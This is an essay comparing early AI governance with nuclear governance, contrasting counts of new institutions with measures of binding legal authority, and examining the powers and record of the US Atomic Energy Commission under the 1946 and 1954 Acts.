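# Counting new institutions or legal powers: two measures of how fast governance arrives, for nuclear energy and AI

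## Two ways to measure how fast governance arrives

Since 2023, governments have founded institutes to test advanced artificial intelligence, met at international summits about its risks and passed laws that apply to it. Observers disagree about whether this is a fast response. Many compare it with the response to nuclear technology after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, on topics from arms races to domestic safety regulation.

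Measured by new institutions, AI governance is well ahead of where nuclear governance was at the same stage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites worldwide, was founded in 1957, twelve years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The first AI safety summit met in Britain in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public notice. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, credited the summit with spurring faster action elsewhere. It cited a White House executive order requiring certain companies to report on training runs and tests, a draft code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies, a new United Nations panel, and the appointment of a first director for the Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies had set up to share safety information. *New opportunities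 are opening up in AI governance* (2023), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also treated the new initiatives as a sign that governments were taking the risks seriously, but said there was still a long way to go.

Observations like these supply the material for an optimistic argument. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. After 1945 the world needed more than a decade to build an international authority for nuclear technology, and it began only after the bomb had destroyed two cities.
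2. Governments began building institutions for advanced AI within about a year of ChatGPT, and before any comparable disaster.
3. So AI governance is ahead of the nuclear timetable.
4. The earlier governance arrives, the likelier a society is to keep a dangerous technology under control.
5. So there is reason for optimism.

The argument that governance has come faster for AI than for nuclear energy does count against the old worry that governments would ignore AI until a catastrophe, since they plainly did not. But the comparison depends on which institution is counted and when the count starts. An international nuclear agency took twelve years from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, while the United States had a national commission with legal powers by 1946. Counting from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 makes every nuclear institution look slower. AI has no agreed counterpart to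 either starting date. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that nothing has yet demonstrated an existential threat from AI as Hiroshima demonstrated the horror of nuclear war, and warns against expecting much from simple analogies.

A larger problem is that the meaning of governance changes between steps 3 and 4. AI governance is "ahead" in that bodies, meetings and documents appeared early. But early governance makes control more likely when it means that somebody can restrain the people who build the technology. The conclusion follows only if the early bodies can do this or will soon be able to.

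One way to measure how fast governance arrives is to count bodies, with each institute, summit, declaration or pledge counting as one. The other is to look for binding authority, meaning a legal power to make others act or stop acting, with a penalty for refusal.

Writers who look for control are more pessimistic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) observed that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so even harsh restrictions would not give governments a monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how. It concluded that policymakers today can hope for only a fraction of the success their predecessors had with nuclear weapons. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, calls the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI a serious start, but says the technology is advancing faster than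 governments can legislate, regulators can hire or courts can assign responsibility. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), calls this the "pacing problem".

Ian Bremmer, president of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, has used both measures. On PBS in 2023, he said that heads of state who had not been asking about AI a year earlier now all treated it as a top priority, and that he had never seen such a thing. He added that companies had the real control over the technology. At a policy dialogue in Abu Dhabi, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nations may soon need 'ministries for future' to manage AI impact*, he said of the major governments that "none of them are moving fast enough". These statements are compatible because governments' attention to AI grew at record speed while their authority over it did not keep pace.

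### The case for counting

Counting new institutions has a practical advantage because the evidence is available early. A government announces an institute on a known day, whereas legal powers take years to come into force and longer to be used. A measure based on powers would therefore be close to zero throughout the early years of any technology, including one that was on its way to firm regulation.

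Schaub, Tosun and colleagues (2022) make this argument about climate policy in *Climate Policy Ambition*. Researchers would like to know how strict each policy is, but data on strictness are hard to gather across many countries and long periods. The number of policies is easier to collect, and Schaub and colleagues argue that it reflects a government's willingness to address the problem. They also point out that a policy must exist before anyone can assess its strictness.

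Counts also make countries comparable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, found no AI-related laws on record among the G20 countries in 2016. By the end of 2025 the United States had passed 25 and South Korea 17. American states passed fewer than 10 such laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. The same survey counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, who rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. Witnesses have no legal powers, but the increase is decent evidence of attention, which brings money, staff and expertise. If a legislature later grants powers over AI, an institute that has spent three years testing models will have people who know how to use them.

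A stronger claim is that voluntary arrangements prepare the way for binding ones. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, note that soft law, meaning norms and declarations without binding force, can shape what states do and expect until harder agreements follow. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights came later. But they also report that the whaling regime stayed about as legalised as it had been, and that the move from fixed to floating exchange rates left that field with less law than before.

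The credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the riskiness of debt, are a fuller example. *Regulation and its Metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) follows them from a voluntary code, issued by an international association of securities regulators in 2004, to a 2009 EU regulation that made registration compulsory. In 2011 the EU gave direct supervision to a new agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The voluntary stage did come before the binding one, but the financial crisis that began in 2007 came between them, when it emerged that the rating agencies had badly misjudged complex mortgage products. An optimist about AI can take little comfort from this sequence, because the appeal of the optimistic argument was that governance had not waited for a disaster.

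Counting also has technical weaknesses. Stanford HAI warns that its tally of national AI strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress", and that one major law can carry more weight than dozens of narrow ones. Totals also depend heavily on what is included. Schaub and colleagues compared three climate databases over the same 44 countries. In 2019 the United States led in a database of policies of every kind, with 366, and in an energy-focused one, with 245. Spain led in a database confined to laws, with 33. The database of laws also omits repealed laws, so a series drawn from it can only rise.

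Worse, a plain count doesn't distinguish rules that extend governance from rules that limit it. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law that limits the government's power to restrict the use of computing, including AI. It adds one to the state's total of AI laws, just as a safety law would. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the corresponding chapter of the previous year's index, gave 59 AI-related federal regulations for 2024. The figure for 2025 was 58, even though a new administration had spent that year turning federal policy towards deregulation.

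### The case for asking about powers

The argument for counting legal powers is that an institution without them depends on the cooperation of the companies it examines. An AI safety institute, a government technical body that studies the risks of advanced models, can usually test a model only if the company agrees. A company has most to gain from refusing when it expects the test to go badly, so the cases that matter most are the most likely to be missing. The staff also know that a harsh report this year may lose them access to next year's model. Both problems can arise without bad faith. Mandatory access, a legal right to see or test a model whether or not its owner agrees, would make the same staff less dependent on the companies.

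One objection is that people follow rules for many reasons besides fear of penalties. Abbott and colleagues reject the idea that law needs a coercive sovereign behind it, and they list concern for reputation and reciprocity among the causes of compliance. A company may well cooperate with a powerless institute because it wants the institute's expertise or hopes to head off stricter rules. These motives are a reason to expect useful work from voluntary bodies in ordinary times, but they give less assurance about a company that has decided refusal is worth the embarrassment.

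The other objection is that legal powers do not guarantee control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the repeated circumvention of American export controls on chips. A regulator can have all the legal powers it needs and still lack the staff to use them, or fail to keep a technology from crossing the border. Binding authority is best understood as something a government produces, and control as a result that may or may not follow. Counting powers comes closer to measuring control than counting institutions does, but it does not measure control directly.

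### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues use three scales to measure how much authority an arrangement carries. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly the rule specifies what they must do. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules.

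Each scale is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water was binding and fairly precise, but delegated almost no authority. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is also binding, but on disarmament it commits its parties only to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which is so loose that a breach would be very hard to prove. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

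The delegation scale is most relevant to AI institutions. For rule-making and implementation, it runs from a forum for negotiations, through recommendations with confidential monitoring and then monitoring with published results, to binding regulations with centralised enforcement. Two bodies with similar names and budgets can rank at opposite ends of the scale.

Abbott and colleagues simplify each scale to high or low, which gives eight combinations. They rank these roughly, giving obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. US–Soviet arms control treaties come third. The G7, which produced the code of conduct that Carnegie counted in 2023, is in the bottom row beside the balance of power. Precision gets the least weight because a vague rule can constrain people more than a precise one. In their example, a rule to "drive slowly" may slow drivers more than a limit of 55 miles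 an hour, if they would have driven at 50 anyway and take "slowly" to mean 40.

The three scales deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, so strictness has to be measured separately. A declaration with no legal force could have the same wording as a treaty, and a treaty could be binding, exact and enforceable in court while requiring almost nothing.

### Density and intensity

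Public policy researchers use a different distinction, between density and intensity. Density is the number of policies or policy instruments in force in a field, and intensity is how strict and far-reaching they are. For example, a country raises density when it caps a second pollutant, and intensity when it lowers an existing cap or extends it to smaller factories.

In *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015) scored the intensity of national climate policies on six components: objectives, scope, integration, budget, implementation and monitoring. They covered energy production policies in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2010, and weighted each policy by its score. A policy with an ambitious goal, wide coverage, funding and monitoring therefore added more to a country's index than a statement of aims alone. Whether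 weighted scores or counts better predict results is a separate, empirical question.

Radaelli and Rangoni tried both families of tools on the credit rating agencies, along with a third that breaks each rule into its grammatical parts. They begin with two cruder measures of regulation that scholars have used, the number of pages in the US Federal Register and the number of regulatory agencies. Neither shows how strict the rules are, because a single sentence can impose a strict prohibition. Later projects at least try to measure obligations by counting words such as "shall" and "must".

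Among the more careful tools, the three legal scales are credited with showing where power lies, particularly the power to settle disputes. But precision is hard to score, and researchers may disagree about whether they are scoring a clause or a whole treaty. Density and intensity show whether policy is growing or shrinking, including cutbacks that leave the law on the books. But researchers have to decide where a policy field ends and what counts as one instrument. For example, new rules on the governance of rating agencies could count as part of the rules on conflicts of interest or as a separate instrument. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different density scores.

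Their discussion also includes formal intensity, a refinement by other scholars that covers the administrative capacity to carry out a rule. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had more than 350 employees in 2024, while the association behind the old voluntary code has a small secretariat. For AI, this supports the case for counting new institutions, since the early institutes were building up staff and expertise.

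In the grammatical approach that the political economist Elinor Ostrom developed with Sue Crawford, a full rule includes an "or else", a stated consequence for breaking it. Without one, it is a norm. The 2004 code had no "or else", while the EU regulation has fines and the loss of registration.

### Six questions for any body

Together these tools suggest a short test. Delegation leads to the question of what an agency may do on its own authority, and obligation to whether the other side may refuse. Monitoring, one of Schaffrin's components, becomes two questions, whether the agency may demand information and whether it may inspect. The "or else" becomes a question about punishment. The last question is included because Radaelli and Rangoni caution that legal texts reveal little about how people use rules in practice. The table applies the test to their case.

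| Question | Voluntary code of 2004 | EU rules from 2009, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the body compel information? | No; the code encouraged openness | Yes; rating agencies must publish methods and performance data, and ESMA can see proprietary data |
| 2. Can it inspect or test? | No | Yes; audits and formal oversight |
| 3. Can it make rules or license? | Guidelines only; anyone could enter the market | Yes; registration is compulsory, and ESMA drafts binding technical standards |
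| 4. Can it stop an activity? | No | Yes; it can revoke a registration |
| 5. Can it punish? | No; only the market could | Yes; fines, which the EU's Court of Justice can review |
| 6. Has it used any of these powers? | It had none to use | The legal texts cannot settle this |

A count would record the change as one code giving way to one regulation and its amendments.

The relation between the two measures is easy to state exactly. Give each body a weight, and let the score of a country be the sum of the weights:

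S = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

If every weight is one, S equals n, the number of bodies. A count is therefore a weighted sum based on the assumption that a committee which meets twice a year matters as much as a regulator that can close a plant.

Suppose country A has ten advisory bodies with no powers and country B has a single licensing agency with all five powers in the table. A leads 10 to 1 if we count bodies, but B leads 5 to 0 if we weight each body by the number of powers it holds. Advisory bodies presumably do some good, so suppose we give each body *a* points for existing plus one point per power. A then scores 10*a* and B scores *a* + 5, so A ranks first only if *a* is greater than 5/9. That means valuing a body's existence more than half as much as the power to license or to shut something down. Someone might accept that assumption, but the plain count leaves it unstated.

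Adding up powers still gives only a rough ranking. It counts a power to request documents the same as a power to halt an activity, and authority over a whole industry the same as authority over one part of it. It also ignores how powers depend on each other, even though a right to stop dangerous work is of little use to an agency that cannot find out what work is going on. The legal scales have a similar problem. Abbott and colleagues ask readers to take their ranking of eight types "indicatively, not as a strict ordering". Radaelli and Rangoni report that later studies have rated the IAEA's degree of legalisation higher or lower depending on which scale the researchers weighted most.

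These doubts don't apply when one agency has every power that another has over the same people, and at least one more. The first agency then has more authority, whatever weights are used. When each has something the other lacks, it is more honest to list the answers and argue about them.

### Four dates

Measuring speed also requires choosing a date, and most institutions have at least four: when they are announced, when they are founded, when their legal powers come into force, and when they first use one. These dates can be far apart. Stanford HAI reported that countries launched AI safety institutes in 2024, but for Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union it recorded only a pledge at the Seoul summit that May. A count taken on the day of the summit would have treated them all alike, but ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, later described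 Japan and Singapore as part of a first wave of countries with operational institutes, and put France, Germany, South Korea and Canada in a second wave.

Laws have the same gaps. Colorado's governor signed an act against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, but in 2025 the legislature moved key compliance dates to mid-2026 to leave time for revisions. Texas passed its AI law in June 2025, after legislators had removed most of the duties it would have placed on private companies, and set it to take effect in January 2026. Measures can also be revoked. The executive order that impressed Carnegie and 80,000 Hours in late 2023 was one of the few measures that autumn that imposed a legal duty. Stanford HAI records that a new president revoked it in early 2025, but a running total of AI initiatives would still include it.

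The choice of date for nuclear governance can reverse the optimistic comparison. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, traces the call for nuclear regulation to the physicist Alvin Weinberg's testimony before a US Senate committee in December 1945, four months after the bombings. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from a security research centre at Stanford, says that within a year of Hiroshima the US government had proposed that the United Nations control nuclear resources and keep them to peaceful uses. Measured by announcements, nuclear governance was about as quick as AI governance and far more ambitious. The proposed international organisation, which was never created, would have had a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity.

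## The US Atomic Energy Commission of 1946

While diplomats argued over an international monopoly, the U.S. Congress created a national one through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act set up the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time civilian commissioners, and gave it ownership of nearly all the plants and materials in the country that could be used to make a bomb. President Harry Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Reporters at Time called the bill "one of the most sweeping laws in U.S. history". Measured by binding authority, it is the strongest early case of nuclear governance, so the Commission's exact powers and their purpose matter.

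### From the May-Johnson bill to the McMahon bill

The army had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The first plan for peacetime came from a wartime advisory panel, the Interim Committee, whose draft reached Congress as the May-Johnson bill. On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had headed the project, testified for the bill alongside the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that the proposed commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites objected because the bill kept nuclear research under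 military control and, with the war over, they wanted to exchange scientific information freely again, according to a Department of Energy account.

Truman withdrew his support late in 1945, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a substitute. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small. He also expected part-time posts to attract more eminent commissioners than full-time ones. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman pressed for a law "with utmost speed" and wanted a commission that could immediately carry out any international agreement on inspection.

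An early version of the McMahon bill focused on research and openness, but at the last minute legislators added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's entry *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in The President and the Bomb. The House also voted to put one military representative on the commission, but Time reported that it backed down when senators insisted on civilians only.

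The two camps disagreed about who should run the commission and how much it should keep secret, but neither wanted a weak one. Even on the points in dispute, they differed less than the slogans implied. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that opponents attacked May-Johnson as a "military" bill, which he considers not entirely true.

The Commission took over the programme in January 1947. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the Commission's first years, says it inherited little more than what remained of the army's wartime organisation and plants.

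### The powers, section by section

Section 4 of the Act made the Commission the exclusive owner of plants for producing fissionable material, and made it unlawful for anyone else to own such a plant or produce the material. The main exception was for research facilities too small to yield enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Section 5(a) defined fissionable material as plutonium, enriched uranium, and anything else that the Commission determined could release substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. All such material in the country, including any not yet produced, became the Commission's property, with compensation for previous owners. The Commission could lend some to a university or company, though never enough for a weapon, and it had to recall the material from anyone who broke its safety standards. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to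 possess or transfer fissionable material without authorisation, to import or export it, or to take part in producing it abroad.

The Act let private owners keep raw uranium and thorium, which it called source material. Once the material had left the ground, however, section 5(b) required a licence to transfer, receive or export it, except in quantities that the Commission considered unimportant. The Commission could order reports on who owned, refined or shipped the material, and could requisition supplies. It could inspect deposits without the owner's consent, but needed consent for exploratory work. Congress also wanted prospectors to find more uranium, so it exempted quantities from reporting if the requirement would discourage prospecting.

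Section 7 required a licence to make, export or operate any device that used atomic energy, except for medical treatment and some research. Before licensing any kind of use, the Commission had to send the president a report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had ninety days in session to consider the report. The Commission could revoke a licence at any time under its own procedures, and had to refuse one that would endanger national security.

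Another clause in section 7 ruled out most of the private nuclear industry that this licensing system seemed to allow. Outside research, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product. An ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium as it runs, so a private company could not get a licence for a nuclear power station.

Section 6 prohibited anyone from making or acquiring atomic weapons without the Commission's authorisation. The Commission could produce them only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

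The Commission's powers to obtain information were just as wide. Section 10(c) authorised it to require reports and records from nuclear researchers and licence holders and to inspect their work. Where research produced fissionable material, the inspections had to be frequent. Section 12(a) added the power to set health and safety standards and to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A witness could not refuse by invoking the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, but could claim immunity from prosecution.

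Section 10 also created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission determined that publication would do no harm. This information was therefore secret by default, whoever discovered it. Contractors and licence holders could not share restricted data with an employee until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had checked that person and the Commission had approved them. The government could not exchange information about industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

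Section 11 extended control to inventions. It abolished patents on anything useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, again with compensation, and gave inventors sixty days to report such discoveries to the Commission. The Commission could also declare a patent on a civilian invention "affected with the public interest", which allowed the Commission and its licence holders to use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

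The penalties are in sections 10 and 16. Each entry below is a maximum, and a court could impose a fine, a prison term or both.

| Offence | Without intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation | With such intent |
|---|---|---|
| Producing, possessing or trading fissionable material, owning a plant for it, or making an atomic weapon, without authority | $10,000 and 5 years | Death or life imprisonment, or $20,000 and 20 years |
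| Disclosing restricted data | $10,000 and 10 years, if the person had reason to believe that it would harm the US or help a foreign nation | Death or life imprisonment, or $20,000 and 20 years |
| Acquiring restricted data, or tampering with it | No separate offence | Death or life imprisonment, or $20,000 and 20 years |
| Most other wilful breaches, including unlicensed use of atomic energy and violations of safety standards | $5,000 and 2 years | $20,000 and 20 years |

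A court could pass a death sentence only if the jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. The lesser penalties in the table are a fair guide to what Congress worried about. Passing on restricted data with reason to believe that it would help another country carried up to ten years in prison, compared with up to two for wilfully breaking a safety standard.

Put to the test of the six questions, the Commission does very well.

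| Question | The Commission under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|
| 1. Can it compel information? | Yes; required reports (sections 5(b), 10(c) and 11) and subpoenas (section 12) |
| 2. Can it inspect or test? | Yes; contractors (section 4), researchers and licence holders (section 10(c)), and mineral deposits (section 5(b)) |
| 3. Can it make rules or license? | Yes; licences for plants, source material and devices (sections 4, 5 and 7) and safety standards (section 12) |
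| 4. Can it stop an activity? | Yes; it can refuse or revoke licences, recall material and ask a court for an injunction (section 16) |
| 5. Can it punish? | Only through the courts; the FBI investigated, and the attorney general had to approve prosecutions over restricted data |
| 6. Has it used any of these powers? | Yes, chiefly to own, produce and keep secret; licences for private power reactors came after 1954 |

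A simple count of new institutions would give one point each to the Commission and the General Advisory Committee, which the Act also established. The Committee's nine civilian members had to meet at least four times a year and received $50 for each day of meetings.

### Access through ownership

The Commission seldom needed its powers of compulsion because it already owned what it wanted to inspect. Section 9 transferred all the government's atomic weapons, fissionable material, plants and technical information to the Commission, including the Manhattan Project's. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1948), Truman said that the government held all fissionable material and production facilities in trust, while leading industrial and research organisations operated the plants and laboratories under contract.

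Those contracts gave the Commission its access. Section 4 required every production contract to oblige the operator to report on its work, submit to frequent inspections, and follow the Commission's safety and security rules. Operators also needed permission to subcontract. A company that refused to let inspectors in would have been keeping the Commission out of a building the Commission owned.

AI regulators start from the opposite position, since private companies build and own nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The 1946 Act shows what a law on mandatory access might contain. It is weaker evidence of how well such a law would work on an unwilling company, because there were hardly any private nuclear developers in the Commission's early years.

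The Act did apply to some outsiders, such as people who mined or shipped uranium, inventors, and anyone who wrote about the bomb. The best-known confrontation came in March 1950, when *Scientific American* was printing an article in which the physicist Hans Bethe urged the government to reconsider building the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The historian Alfred McCoy, writing in the magazine in 2020, recounts that the Commission had seen a draft and sent a telegram to bar publication. When asked what was objectionable, it replied that any details could compromise national security. It eventually accepted some cuts, but about 3,000 copies had already been printed.

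The copies were burned on 20 March. Dan Vergano, in a later article for Scientific American, writes that a Commission agent seized and burned them and supervised the melting of the printing plates. In McCoy's account, one of the magazine's own managers proposed burning as more secure than shredding, and the Commission's security officers agreed. The publisher, Gerard Piel, gave the story to the *New York Times* and threatened to take any further censorship to the Supreme Court.

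The episode counts as a fast use of power against an outside party, but the target was an article arguing against the government's weapons policy. Piel protested that strict compliance with the Commission's policies would make it impossible to teach physics.

### Production

The Commission's other main task was to make bombs, and it started with very few. Wellerstein writes that in 1947 there was fissile material for 13 bombs, but none was in a usable state, so an atomic attack would have taken weeks to prepare. According to a document in an archive kept by the non-profit ICAAD, there were parts for probably seven bombs in April 1947, and none was completely assembled.

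Section 4 directed the Commission to produce fissionable material, or arrange for others to produce it, and required the president to set the quantity at least once a year. Weapons soon took most of the money. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall put their share of atomic energy spending at 98%, according to notes by David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948). Hewlett and Duncan describe a drift from hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy towards a programme dominated by military needs. By the end of 1952 the Commission had an arsenal, a much larger network of plants and a dozen experimental or research reactors. Wellerstein puts the stockpile at around 1,000 bombs when Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953.

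Judged by the aims Congress gave it, the Commission was a success. Someone who wants governance to limit the number of dangerous weapons would call the same record a failure, even though the Commission's legal powers are the same in both assessments.

### Other countries

The Commission could own all the plutonium in the United States, but it had no authority over plutonium in the Soviet Union, which exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Act's measures against foreign programmes were secrecy, export bans and a prohibition on helping to produce fissionable material abroad. These may have slowed other countries, but they could not stop a state with its own uranium and physicists.

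The restrictions also applied to allies. Britain had taken part in the wartime project, and Hewlett and Duncan devote two chapters to the strained attempts to restore cooperation while the British planned to produce their own plutonium.

As a national law, the Act could not be expected to bind the Soviet Union. International control was the task of the separate United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and section 8 provided that a future treaty would override any conflicting part of the Act. But the optimistic argument about AI is about whether society can control a technology, and the US Commission controlled only one country's share of nuclear technology. Its powers also did nothing to slow the arms race that followed. When Truman decided in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb, the US Commission was the agency with the authority to build it.

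### Private reactors and the 1954 Act

The case for treating the Commission as a model of safety regulation rests mainly on the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, in which the U.S. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. Section 101 required a licence to build, own or transfer a reactor. Section 103 allowed commercial licences of up to forty years for applicants who agreed to follow the Commission's safety standards and supply the information it needed to protect the public. The government still owned the nuclear fuel. Section 25 created an Inspection Division to check whether contractors, licence holders and the Commission's staff obeyed the law.

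Eight years after its creation, the Commission had a growing group of outside developers to regulate for the first time. For the reactors that would demonstrate the value of nuclear power, Congress called in section 104 for the "minimum amount" of regulation compatible with security and public safety.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), the regulator's own history, describes the licensing process. A company first submitted a safety analysis for its proposed reactor. The Commission's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed the analysis, and the commissioners then decided whether to grant a construction permit. Once the plant was complete and met all the safety requirements, the company could obtain a licence to load fuel and start it up. The Commission judged each case separately because the technology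 was too new for general standards. For example, it was still uncertain how some metals behaved under radiation.

In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex type than the usual water-cooled designs, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which advocates for advanced reactors, reports that the Commission withheld the committee's findings from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the application was still under review, and the Commission then issued a conditional construction permit.

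There is a reasonable defence for granting the permit, but withholding the report is harder to defend. Licensing had two stages so that builders could begin while engineers settled the remaining questions, and the reactor still needed an operating licence. Walker writes that officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no alternative, given the state of the technology and their commitment to developing it rapidly.

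The Commission could have refused the permit, so a lack of powers does not explain the outcome. It also had the job of promoting the industry it regulated, and Walker concludes that by favoring its military and promotional duties, it gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend the 1954 system as a guide for AI. They credit a single federal regulator with helping the United States develop and commercialise nuclear technology safely. They want clear, central rules that encourage commercial growth, which the 1954 Act did provide. But the Detroit case suggests that they should worry more about making the same agency responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe.

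### Who oversaw the Commission

Most of the prohibitions in the 1946 Act applied to any "person". Section 18 defined that term to include other government agencies, and therefore the army, but not the Commission or its staff when they were carrying out authorised functions. The offences in the Act so mostly did not apply to the authorised work of the Commission, which both issued the safety standards and ran the largest nuclear operation in the country.

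The Commission had to report to Congress every January and July, and people affected by its decisions could challenge them in court. The main outside check was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators, nine representatives, its own staff and subpoena power. The Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". A later committee publication dates the committee's first organisation to 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Act, though it was not fully operating until 1947.

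The congressional committee exercised substantial political oversight, but it often pushed for more nuclear development. In 1956 two of its members introduced a bill that would have ordered the Commission to build six pilot power plants, and the bill narrowly failed. The committee did fight the Commission over the Detroit reactor. But no independent body had the power to stop a project on safety grounds. The advisory committee on reactor safety could warn the commissioners, but they were free to disagree.

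### The dispute over custody

The Commission's hold on finished weapons is an example of a power that an agency can lose without a change in the law. The Commission kept the weapons unless the president directed it to deliver them to the armed forces, which Section 6 let him do "from time to time". Military officers were planning for a war with weapons they could not touch, and at first they could not even practise with the casings, which counted as restricted data.

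On 21 July 1948 the military chiefs formally asked Truman to transfer custody of the bomb. The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948) records their main reasons, which were that the people who would have to deliver the bomb should be familiar with it and that command should be unified. Lilienthal answered that the bomb's international and diplomatic implications made it more than another weapon, and that the Commission could look after and improve the weapons more efficiently. Truman said that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. Three days later he publicly called custody a proper function of the civil authorities.

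The victory did not last. Wellerstein traces the change through a series of small decisions:

- In June 1950 Truman let the military keep 90 bomb assemblies without their nuclear cores, for training.
- In April 1951 he sent a small number of complete weapons to Guam under military control, without first consulting the Commission.
- By 1959 Eisenhower had given the Defense Department full control of all the weapons dispersed to bases overseas.

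In early 1953 the Commission held all but a few dozen of the country's bombs. By 1961 the military held about 90% of a stockpile of some 18,000. Wellerstein attributes the change to the worsening Cold War, to later commissioners who fought less hard to keep custody, and to new weapon designs whose cores were difficult to store separately. According to The President and the Bomb, the legal provision on custody did not change substantially over this period, even when Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

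The law had always given the president the final decision, so the Commission's custody depended on his support. Someone scoring the Act's provisions in 1961 would still have found a civilian agency in charge of the bombs. Wellerstein nevertheless thinks civilian custody did some good early on, and suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes in those years could have been disastrous.

### Strength and purpose

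The six questions measure the strength of an authority, but not its purpose. Equally strong authorities can serve entirely different purposes. A censor and a safety inspector, for example, may have the same right to enter a building and the same power to shut it down.

Truman's 1948 statement named four principles behind the Act: civilian control, public ownership until people understood the technology and could reduce its hazards, secrecy until there were international controls, and continued research. The list includes safety as a reason for public ownership, and section 12 of the Act gave the Commission real authority over it. But the heaviest penalties protected material and secrets, and most of the money went to weapons.

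The 1946 Commission is a good standard for how much power a government can take over a new technology within a year. It is a much weaker standard for protecting the public, and no standard at all for restraining other countries. An AI agency with fewer powers could protect the public better if it used them for that purpose, whereas a very powerful one might mainly try to keep models out of foreign hands or speed up their development at home.

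An agency's strength still matters, because a legislature can change the purpose of a powerful agency faster than it can build a new one. In 1954 Congress gave the job of licensing private reactors to the Commission, which already had inspectors, technical staff and control over the fuel. The Commission also kept its old purposes. Congress separated them from regulation in 1974, when it abolished the Commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

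## The UN Atomic Energy Commission and the slow growth of inspection powers

The first international body for nuclear technology is older than the US Commission. The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima. The new body had no power over any state, company or laboratory, and it closed six years later without acquiring any. Inspectors gained binding rights later, in steps from 1957 to 1997.

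### A mandate to make proposals

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN atomic energy commission in November 1945, and the Soviet Union joined the proposal a month later. The UN General Assembly approved it by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting.

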